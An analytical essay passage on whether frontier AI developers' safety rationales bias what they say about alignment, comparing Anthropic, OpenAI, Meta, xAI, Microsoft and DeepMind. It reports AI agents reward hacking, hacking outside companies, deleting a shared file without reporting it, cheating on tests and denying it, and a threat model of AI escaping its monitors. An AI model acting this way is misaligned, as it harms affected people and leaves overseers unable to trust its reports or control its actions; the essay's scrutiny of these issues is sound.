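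The argument is limited because Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist, leaving future generations for later work. If future generations count too, extinction is a vastly greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive, and a delay of some decades is a comparatively small one. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on that view, even very long delays can be best if they make survival more likely. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which considers humanity as a whole, finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. If the acceptable risk is anywhere near that low, alignment has to be very likely to succeed, so the developer's case again depends on solving alignment.

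Governments seldom plan for people who might live thousands of years from now, so ignoring them is less unusual than it may sound. But existing people also disagree with each other. Bostrom reckons that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, who have more to lose and can wait. Nobody has asked either group what they want. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worried about AI killing him before he reaches 65.

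Defenders of a quick launch also worry that a pause might never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that current progress depends on investment momentum that would be hard to restart, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) considers the danger of a permanent stop low. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again, and argues that people are unlikely to forget about superintelligence if it would really be so valuable.

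The argument is also a stronger case for somebody building superintelligence than for any particular company building it. If others will build it anyway, as developers usually say, the cures will arrive without the company, which can claim credit only for making them arrive sooner. That could matter a great deal, since about 62 million people die each year. But to claim this credit, the company has to present speeding up the field as a benefit, and Anthropic has always treated it as a downside.

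Bostrom doesn't offer his analysis as a policy recommendation. A company would find it awkward to adopt as one, because it would have to tell the public that its AI might well kill them and that the risk is, on average, worth taking for them.

### Accepting AI as humanity's successor

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this, not fear it. A developer who finds replacement by AI acceptable doesn't need to claim that alignment is solvable, because on that view losing control to AI is not necessarily a catastrophe.

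This justification fully avoids the need to solve alignment only if any successor will do. A superintelligence might have no experiences, or spend its existence on something nobody would consider worthwhile. One commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, listing reasons failure might be less bad than pessimists think, suggests that AI might turn out to be "a pretty interesting successor species", but also notes that consciousness is confusing. A developer who wanted to ensure a worthy successor would have to shape its aims reliably, which is close to the alignment problem with a different goal.

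Someone could welcome a succession in which people choose, over many generations, to leave more and more to AI, without welcoming an AI that killed everybody next year. But a gradual, voluntary handover requires AI that respects people's choices in the meantime. Alignment is unnecessary only if humans have no say in the succession. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives that kind of succession as a reason to build AI, and it is hard to imagine many customers or voters accepting it.

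### Denying that the risk is large

A developer could also say that the risk is small whatever alignment research achieves. The psychologist Steven Pinker has long argued that intelligence doesn't by itself bring a desire to dominate, and that people project this desire onto machines. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), Alexander reports that Pinker describes his main contribution to the debate as reasonable arguments that AI might not be so dangerous. (Alexander considers his public writing on the subject dishonourable.)

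If Pinker is right, it matters little whether alignment methods arrive before or after very capable systems. But an AI can do harm without wanting to dominate anyone. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while working on a task unrelated to the company. The lack of a will to power therefore isn't enough to rule out a catastrophe, though the attack doesn't show that one is likely.

Decker's position is narrower. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least the next three years. After that, he considers the most likely threat to be an AI that escapes the AI systems monitoring it for long enough to cause a disaster, for instance with biological weapons or by convincing governments that they are under nuclear attack. He thinks companies can reduce this danger by taking costly precautions. So he denies that the catastrophe is near, but he still relies on developers being able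 to keep their systems under control when it becomes possible. (His post was sponsored by Mechanize, an AI company, though he says that his views are independent.)

Anyone who calls the risk small because existing training methods already make AI reliable is claiming that alignment is solved. They need the same evidence as anyone else who makes that claim.

A developer that believes the risk is small whether or not alignment is solved has no need to solve it, but it also gives up the safety rationale for building AI, because a careful company would have little danger to remove, as in the nearly trivial case of the simple model. Anthropic and OpenAI could not adopt this position without withdrawing years of warnings. It is much easier to adopt for a company that never claimed to be building AI for the sake of safety.

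## Developers without a safety mission and how they talk about alignment

Many companies at or near the frontier have never claimed that the world needs them to make AI safe. Meta has its social networks, Microsoft its software and Alibaba its online shops. If alignment proved unsolvable, they would lose a promising line of business but not their reason to exist. They are a useful comparison group because, if a safety rationale pushes developers to claim that alignment is solvable in time, developers without one should talk about alignment differently.

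The simple model suggests that a safety rationale works only if alignment is moderately difficult, so developers who rely on one have a reason to call the problem difficult but solvable. Other developers have no such reason, and between them they have ignored the problem, denied it, redefined it, left it to their lawyers and admitted that nobody has a solution.

### Silence and denial

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a policy on severe risks from their models. Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind are on the list, and so are Amazon and Nvidia. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not. (The list appears to date from late 2025, so they may have published something since.)

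A missing policy could mean that a company considers the problem unimportant, works on it without telling anyone, or discusses it only with its own government. But Anthropic could hardly stay silent, because a company that says it exists to make AI safer has to explain how it plans to do that.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S.", partly because the language models of the time lacked lasting memory and could not plan. His job at Meta doesn't fully explain this view. Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, came to the opposite conclusion, and Meta itself never went as far as LeCun did. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that superintelligence "will raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be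 careful about which models it released openly.

### Alignment as a reliable product

Zuckerberg set out a much fuller position in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026. He describes the conventional view as the belief that, given enough time, people can align AI to produce a single benevolent superintelligence. He calls this view "fundamentally flawed" because people's values conflict and no single system could be good to everyone. He would rather give each person and business a superintelligent agent that pursues its owner's goals, and let the agents keep each other in check. For example, a person with the only superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but Zuckerberg expects that if everyone had one, people would use them to repair the weaknesses.

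This mainly answers the question of whose values AI should serve. The technical problem remains, since each of those agents still has to do what its owner intends. Zuckerberg agrees that "solving alignment is required" before billions of people will adopt such agents. He then reasons backwards from adoption, writing that if billions of people are using and scrutinising personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests".

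The logic is valid, but the premise is doubtful. People decide whether to trust a product mostly from everyday results. They would notice an agent that ordered the wrong ingredients for a cake, but not one that would turn against them once it had the chance. Good audit results are limited in the same way, although Anthropic's auditors have more tools than ordinary users.

Customer adoption also can't test systems that customers never use. Zuckerberg worries that a lab's self-improving AI might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power and so outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies reserve the "significant majority" of their computing power for people's own goals. But suppose people direct 90 units of computing power and a self-improving AI directs 10. If only the AI has the hundredfold gain, its 10 units are equivalent to 1,000.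 The proposal works if the AI's discoveries quickly reach everyone else, which depends on people still controlling the AI.

Zuckerberg wants labs to watch a self-improving system's objectives and to coordinate if they see any sign of harmful behaviour. He is also giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. But he warns that slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead.

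His critics were not reassured. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, pointed to at least three occasions on which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies. Chan and Ortutay (2026) quoted another critic, who supports open-source AI but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems designed by Meta.

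Zuckerberg calls the balance of power "the foundation of safety" and says the future will be better if Meta leads than if labs that build for governments and large companies lead. This argument resembles a safety rationale, but Meta could abandon it and still sell advertisements.

### Truth-seeking and compliance with the law

Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, was called xAI until it became part of his rocket company. It fits the comparison group less well than it seems to, because Musk first justified it on safety grounds. In 2023 he said the world needed an alternative approach to AI to avoid the destruction of humanity, and that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI". He reasoned that an AI with a real curiosity about the universe would probably spare people, "because we are an interesting part of the universe" (quoted in Roth).

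Musk has continued to maintain that "rigorous adherence to truth is the only way to build safe AI". Marcus quotes this in *Musk, Grok, and "rigorous adherence to truth"* and wishes that Musk would hold himself to the same standard. The theory has a large gap, because accurate beliefs do not determine an AI's goals. An AI that found humans interesting might keep only a few to study, or decide it could learn more by using the Earth for something else. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, considers Musk "more confused than ever about alignment".

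Musk's other remarks don't show a settled position. Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that Musk would want to be there to see it even if AI turned out to be bad for humanity. In August 2026 he told SpaceX's staff that they would "effectively be the parents of the AI", because the company planned to train its Grok models on their work and Grok would inherit their beliefs (Fortune, 2026). He presented the training partly as a way to make Grok more capable.

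The company's formal documents are much drier. In August, xAI (2025) published a framework covering two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. By the end of the year, xAI had revised it and stated that it complied with California's new law on frontier AI. The next version (xAI, 2026) takes its risk categories, including loss of control, from a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

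These documents show that regulation can make a company write about loss of control regardless of what its founder thinks. They are poor evidence of what anyone at the company believes, because a developer would have to fill in the same sections whether it expected alignment to fail or considered it easy.

The first framework also did little to constrain the company. It treated the risk of loss of control as acceptable if a model lied in less than half of cases on MASK, a test of whether models under pressure contradict what they otherwise appear to believe. AI Lab Watch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, called that standard crazy. A week later, xAI announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. According to AI Lab Watch, the company never directly acknowledged breaking its own rule. It said that the model was less capable than Grok 4 and that few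 people would use it as a general assistant. Grok 4 had come out that July without a safety report (Fortune, 2025).

### Alignment as an unsolved technical problem

Microsoft fits the prediction best. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a superintelligence team in November 2025. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) wrote that nobody he had met in AI development, safety research or policy had "a reassuring answer" to how anyone can guarantee that superintelligence is safe, an admission that would be awkward for Anthropic. He distinguishes *containment*, securing and controlling a system, from alignment, making it care enough about humans not to harm them. He argues that because a superintelligence could keep improving itself, people would have to achieve both "constantly, in perpetuity", and every company and government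 would have to take part. Until someone finds an answer, he wants people to consider routes away from superintelligence as well as towards it.

He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

Microsoft is building what Suleyman calls humanist superintelligence. He wants systems that focus on particular fields, such as medicine, and have limited autonomy, and he believes they pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges". His example is a diagnostic system that solved 85% of a medical journal's difficult cases, while human doctors solved about 20% at best.

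The example only partly supports Suleyman. The system coordinates general-purpose language models, so someone still has to make those models reliable. He also wants to give everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, act and feel supported, which is not a narrow field. And he promises "all the goodness of science and invention without the 'uncontrollable risks' part", which is about as optimistic as anything Amodei has written. Suleyman can be pessimistic about aligning superintelligence in general because he believes Microsoft has a way around the problem.

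Google DeepMind lies somewhere between Microsoft and Anthropic. It has a large safety programme and a published framework, but its parent company, Alphabet, would survive comfortably on search and advertising if DeepMind announced that alignment was hopeless. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits DeepMind with extending its framework to cover misalignment, manipulation and internal use of models. It also recommends that DeepMind "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments", and says it is unclear who at DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

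DeepMind and Meta have accepted some outside scrutiny. Along with Anthropic and OpenAI, they took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the danger from misaligned agents that companies use internally. Evidently, companies can have reasons other than a safety rationale for letting evaluators in.

### How often their agents cheat

The way a company talks about alignment may have little to do with how its models behave. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of these tests is for *reward hacking*, in which an agent games the measure of success or oversteps its bounds instead of doing the job properly. The tracker reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file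 that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives more of the ranking:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
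| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that the open-weight models, which anyone can download, include one from Moonshot. One could conclude that companies with a safety mission build better-behaved agents.

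The two Google models, at 8.0% and 62.8%, give reason to doubt that conclusion. They share a developer, a parent company and a published framework, yet the gap between them is more than seven times the gap between Gemini 4 Neon and the best model in the table. A reader who judged Google by Gemini 3.8 Flash alone would think it cared less about alignment than Musk does, although Gemini 4 Neon did better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Since Google's mission is the same for both models, the difference must come from something else, such as how Google trained each one, how capable each one is or how much effort went into fixing this fault. These factors also differ between companies, so they could explain much of the other variation in the table.

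The figures are not very precise either. The 95% range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to GPT-6.2 Astra's or to Gemini 4 Neon's. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The companies rank differently on other tests. Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's own test of *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Future of Life Institute (2025) reproduced scores from a Stanford safety benchmark on which Alibaba's model got 0.79 out of 1. That was below OpenAI's 0.93 and Anthropic's 0.90 but above the scores of Google DeepMind (0.74), Meta (0.71) and xAI (0.40), all three of which have published safety policies. DeepSeek's model, with 0.48, also outscored xAI's.

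People who look hard for cheating also find it almost everywhere. When NIST, the American standards agency, checked 40 hacking exercises, it caught two OpenAI models finding solutions online and no models from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Anthropic. But in *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 frontier models on similar exercises and found that all but one model cheated. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Increasingly stern warnings reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but made four models worse. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

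Meta's conduct looks more careful than Zuckerberg's letter would suggest. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* lists loss of control as one of three risk areas that the company formally evaluates. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found "little propensity for reward hacking" in the model, though this was a self-assessment. Meta has also built HackBench, a public test of whether AI can catch research agents that cheat. According to Yang (2026) in the Chinese outlet DoNews, the agents' records typically run to more than a million characters and contain 264 commands on average, of which usually only one is a cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms, and one of Meta's models came second with 61.47. Meta's researchers call this kind of detection a precondition for deploying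 such agents. If they are right, nobody yet meets the precondition very well, and ordinary users who check their personal agents will miss a lot.

### Ordinary reasons to sound optimistic

Meta's public position on alignment became more relaxed between July 2025 and August 2026, though the company had not adopted a safety mission. Its commercial situation is enough to explain the change. Meta wants billions of people to trust its agents with their health, money and private messages, and companies seldom tell customers that nobody knows how to control the product. Zuckerberg thinks a lead of even two months is "incredibly valuable", which gives him a strong reason to oppose rules that would delay a release. Meta announced a new open model, Muse Glimmer, on the day he published his letter. A few weeks earlier it had launched an advertising campaign with the line "Call us optimists, call us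 dreamers", which Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) describes as part of a broader paid effort. PPC Land, a marketing publication, pointed out that his letter of about 6,500 words never mentions advertising, which pays for much of the computing power he describes.

Pessimism about alignment can also be good for business. Until shortly before Suleyman's announcement, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and limited the size of the models it could train (Fortune, 2025). A company that starts late risks little by saying that the leaders have no reassuring answer, and it benefits if customers then prefer a more restrained product. Suleyman may well believe what he said, but saying it harmed Microsoft less than it would harm Anthropic.

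Meta has no safety mission to protect, yet it is at least as optimistic about alignment as Anthropic. This counts against the simplest version of the critics' case, that companies are optimistic because they have such a mission. The comparison cannot show that Anthropic's mission has no effect, because it covers so few companies and they differ in many other ways. Anthropic also has a product to sell, and either the product or the mission could make it more optimistic.

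Anthropic's warnings are harder to explain as ordinary salesmanship. Zuckerberg finds it "surprising" that so many people developing AI talk of doom, and commercially he has a point. Apart from legal protection, a company that only wanted to sell AI would have little reason to tell investors that its technology might pose an existential risk. A safety rationale for building AI requires both a warning that it is dangerous and hope that alignment can be solved. If Anthropic's mission has shaped what it says about alignment, the effect should be clearest in that combination, since companies without such a mission are often optimistic too.

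## The case that dependence distorts what developers say

Many critics argue that if a developer needs to hold that alignment is solvable in time, outsiders should give less weight to what it says on the subject.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener starts with even odds that alignment is solvable in time. An impartial expert would say "yes" 80% of the time if it is and 20% if it isn't, so a "yes" should raise the listener's estimate to 80%. A developer that needs the answer to be yes might say "yes" 96% of the time if alignment is solvable and 70% if it isn't, so its "yes" should raise the estimate only to 58%. A "no" from the developer should lower the estimate to 12%, compared with 20% after a "no" from the expert, because the developer has more reason to avoid saying it.

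A biased assurance is therefore weak evidence that alignment will succeed, but it isn't evidence that alignment will fail. How much to discount it depends on how a company's need for a belief affects what its people think and say.

### Believing what one needs to believe

*Motivated reasoning* means weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants or needs, usually without noticing. Bengio says he did this for years and could not keep it up once ChatGPT came out and he realised how far the field had advanced towards systems that nobody knew how to control. He was a professor with no frontier company to defend and no safety mission, so love of the work was apparently enough to bias him. But he is describing this in hindsight, and people who have changed their minds may be too quick to call their old view a bias.

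Experiments can avoid that problem. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the documents from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One student in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each privately predicted the judge's award, with a bonus for accuracy, before the pair tried to negotiate a settlement. When students learned their roles before reading the documents, plaintiffs predicted awards about $18,500 higher than defendants did, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle.

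The experimenters assigned the roles, so the students' earlier opinions can't explain the difference. Having a side while reading the evidence was enough to skew a prediction they were paid to get right. AI leaders also have a side, and far more at stake. But they have thought about the problem for years under constant criticism, which might correct the bias or harden it, so we can't infer much from the experiment about how large their bias is. Students on both sides showed the bias, and full-time critics of AI companies have a side too.

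Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes how such reasoning can work at a company with a safety mission. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left in late summer 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He argues that if employees think their company is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have a strong altruistic case for keeping it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to stay at the frontier. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind.

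He also thinks Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, because the more charitably it sees them, the harder it is to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds. He did not appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left. He had been proud of his work, and found it deeply unsettling to consider that it might have made the world worse.

The distortion Zarkesh describes mostly concerns other companies, and alignment only indirectly. In the simple model, a low opinion of competitors raises *r0*, the risk if others build AI without the developer. A belief that the race can't be stopped raises *q*, the chance that they will. Either belief makes joining the race look better, even to someone who is frank about how hard alignment is. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, noticed something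 similar. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

If dependence distorts leaders' judgment, they should judge their competitors more harshly than well-informed outsiders do, and their views should have shifted in a convenient direction since they took their jobs. Steady views would be evidence against distortion. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, but those warnings concern the danger of AI and don't show how hopeful the leaders were about alignment.

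Negotiations over pacing may provide a better test. Zarkesh fears that Anthropic will struggle to trust its competitors or to accept a rule that would make it lose its position, especially since there will be reasonable arguments against almost any rule. He calls OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity figures "a true olive branch", because OpenAI had no assurance that others would do the same. Anthropic responded by publishing its own loss curve, which is a small point in its favour. Accepting a limit that hurt Anthropic more than OpenAI would count for much more.

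### Who joins and who stays

A company's staff can also be more optimistic than the rest of the field without anyone having changed their mind. Imagine ten researchers who put the chance of solving alignment in time at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Their average is 50%. If the three most pessimistic refuse to work for a frontier developer, the average among the other seven is 65%. A journalist who interviewed only the developer's staff would hear more optimistic estimates than the whole group would give, even though every answer was sincere.

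This is a *selection effect*. It predicts that recruits are already optimistic when they arrive, whereas motivated reasoning predicts that they become more optimistic afterwards. A company could distinguish the two by asking its staff for estimates when they join and every year after. Pessimists who join and stay would count against a strong selection effect, and Anthropic has some prominent ones.

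Coxon wrote in his resignation that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he was correct. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger's personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Hubinger added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". This is the kind of inconvenient answer that deserves extra weight. (The head of an alignment team does have some reason to say that alignment needs more work, but hardly to say that his employer has no plan.)

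Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified by the risks of what they are building. Many safety researchers he knows feel their companies are trapped, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. In a passage that Bengio quotes, Coxon told Time magazine of a similar atmosphere of "almost resignation", in which people accept the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they see a decent chance that "the whole thing just spirals out of control".

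So the people who stay needn't be optimistic about alignment. Many of them seem to believe the race will go on with or without them, which is again a claim about *q*. Selection would produce that pattern too, since people who think quitting could slow the race are more likely to quit. If this is right, outsiders have more reason to discount what staff say about whether the race is inevitable than what they say about how hard alignment is.

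As Anthropic grows, it may be selecting less strongly for people who believe in its mission. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei worries that new hires are not there for the mission. Such hires would have less need to believe in Anthropic's safety rationale, but also less reason to speak up if it failed.

Former employees are also a selected group. Zarkesh says that not many people leave Anthropic, and those who leave and publish their reasons must be rarer still. People who have given up a job on principle may want to believe they had to. Some also have new employers with a stake in the debate. Benton, for example, was about to join METR. In his letter, Bengio urges researchers to leave for groups like LawZero, the non-profit he founded, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million.

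In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) sensibly argues that Coxon can describe common, though presumably not universal, thinking at the two companies, but that some of his other claims are speculative or outside his expertise. Coxon and Benton have left Anthropic, but Hubinger, who stayed, agrees with them about the mood there, which makes their account more credible.

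### Research that fits the plan

A developer can bias the evidence by choosing what to study, even if it reports every result honestly. If it funds ten projects on making its plan work and none on whether the plan could fail, its papers will be encouraging on average.

The best evidence of such bias comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, drew on 75 papers comparing drug and medical device studies by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable efficacy results, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 in every 100 other studies had favourable conclusions, about 67 in every 100 sponsored ones would. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference.

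AI developers are more deeply involved in their research than most drug sponsors, because their own employees do much of it, on models that outsiders can't fully examine. They also have more room to interpret results hopefully, because drug trials measure agreed outcomes, such as survival, while there is no agreed measure of whether a method would align a superintelligence. But the review could not randomly assign sponsors to drugs, so part of the gap may exist because companies pay for trials of treatments that already look promising. If the bias in AI were about as large as in medicine, it would justify giving favourable findings moderately less weight, but not ignoring them.

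In AI, this mechanism predicts that developers will prefer safety research that needs frontier models, improves products or can keep up with a fast release schedule. Anthropic's case for studying large models and OpenAI's plan to have AI do alignment research both fit this prediction, though both companies gave scientific reasons that may well be correct. Bengio thinks safety efforts at the companies sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

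David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years at the company. In an Atlantic essay quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argues that OpenAI's gradual deployment "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as systems become more capable. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wants AI companies to work as rigorously as a nuclear plant and thinks OpenAI moves from launch to launch too quickly to take enough care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

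Robinson objects to a method that also suits developers' business interests. If developers learn mainly by releasing models, safety research gives them a reason to keep releasing. That doesn't make the method wrong, but a company that profits from releases is poorly placed to notice when the method stops working.

Research designed to show that a developer's own plan fails would count against this mechanism, particularly if the developer published the results and changed the plan. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with publishing valuable alignment research and recently moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. Whether that move reduces the bias depends on which questions the researchers are allowed to ask.

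### What reaches the public

Company lawyers and communications staff may soften an honest view before anyone outside reads it. If they do, we would expect official statements to be more reassuring than what employees say when speaking for themselves, and mistakes in those statements to usually make the company look better.

Anthropic has made one mistake that fits this argument. After incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, the company told Congress in a letter that the best explanation was a misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later backed away from this claim. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei has accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter better. A single mistake proves little. A better test would be to collect all the statements that developers have corrected and count how many had been too reassuring.

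Carlsmith showed his essay about joining Anthropic to its communications staff before publishing it, though he said he spoke only for himself. The published version still contains his doubts about the company, so review doesn't always remove awkward opinions. But readers can't tell how often employees leave things out because they expect a review.

Leaders may also choose hopeful words deliberately. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) writes, "I believe deeply in our ability to prevail." The same essay warns against "doomerism", which for him includes both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI's risks. He calls the first false and self-fulfilling, and recalls that sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024 led to a backlash. These are reasonable concerns about how to talk to the public. But anyone who thinks pessimism can cause failure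 has a reason to sound hopeful whatever the evidence, so listeners should treat such hope partly as encouragement.

Amodei isn't always more reassuring than his staff. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that when Coxon resigned, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei's agreement made Coxon's warning more credible, and he then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

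### Salaries and shares

Shares in a frontier developer would probably fall if it announced that nobody could align its future systems, so employees who own shares have a financial reason not to say so. If money strongly affects what employees say, they should become more candid after selling their shares, and resignations over safety should tend to come after shares have *vested* (become the employee's to keep). If employees speak candidly even when it costs them a lot of money, that would be evidence against a strong effect.

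Resigning cost Coxon his Anthropic shares. Mills reports that Coxon left after four months, when the shares vest only after six, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly. Mills also notes that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested, as we would expect if financial incentives affect when researchers leave.

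Benton defends Hubinger by saying that Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money to be made from language models. Wealth can't have caused a concern that came before it, though it could still affect what someone is willing to do about that concern.

Examples like these show that money doesn't determine what everyone says. But they don't show how many people have kept quiet, and the people with the most to lose are the least likely to explain their silence. Financial pressure can also change what companies do without making anyone believe something false. Benton says competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt them too much. Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would have to later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to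 cut corners."

### Whether Anthropic acts on its beliefs

Some critics look for distortion in the gap between a developer's warnings and its conduct. In April 2026, Anthropic called a model named Mythos Preview too dangerous to make publicly available. It later released Fable, a version with guardrails. The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable and the latest Mythos, apparently because someone had found a way round Fable's guardrails, and Anthropic argued that the order was a misunderstanding. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, written that June, Thompson (2026) asks why a company that thought Mythos so dangerous would release Fable at all, or resist a government that was doing what the company claimed to want.

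He sympathises with people who conclude that the warnings are marketing, but he doesn't conclude that himself. He finds Anthropic's actions commercially understandable, because free alternatives may become good enough to leave a developer with a commodity that earns little, but he finds its justifications for them unique. He argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the government. Molly White's page *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* reproduces a passage, apparently from the same essay, which adds that the justifications work because "to Anthropic, they aren't justifications", and that the company sincerely believes it alone is worried enough about superintelligence.

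Vendrov (2026), who had worked at Anthropic three years earlier, reaches a similar view in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*. He thinks people at Anthropic will generally do whatever increases its power, as long as it doesn't make them look like the bad guys. He says they want to look good to themselves, to history and to the public, and that the company makes serious sacrifices for this. His theory is hard to test because it predicts both sacrifices and self-interest. Thompson's is easier to test, since it would be wrong if Anthropic's safety reasoning often led to decisions that hurt its business.

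In November, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute charged that Anthropic does not behave sensibly given its own leaders' worldview, and that its communications are "slimy". He writes that AI company leaders say they can't stop AI development but can race more safely than their competitors. He isn't sure whether it is moral to build such a technology on those terms, but he is sure that anyone who takes on the responsibility must do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

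To support the charge about communications, he cites Amodei's interview with Anderson Cooper. When asked about human extinction, Amodei turned to Coxon's resignation and insisted that Anthropic had not been Coxon's main concern. Coxon denied this almost immediately.

The charge about conduct is harder to judge, since almost nobody does everything in their power. Amodei had called for a slowdown two months before Soares wrote, and announced the six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run eleven days after. A company that thought there was a substantial chance of human extinction could certainly do more. But its leaders might hold back because they doubt their own warnings or because they think they have no choice. Bengio suspects the latter, writing that the heads of the big labs don't act like people who "truly believe they have a choice".

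Amodei gave his fullest defence in October, in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, whose job includes scrutinising AI companies. Calvin had listed nine reasons to doubt Anthropic, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a revised safety policy that dropped unilateral commitments to slow or stop. He also cited the letter to Congress, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

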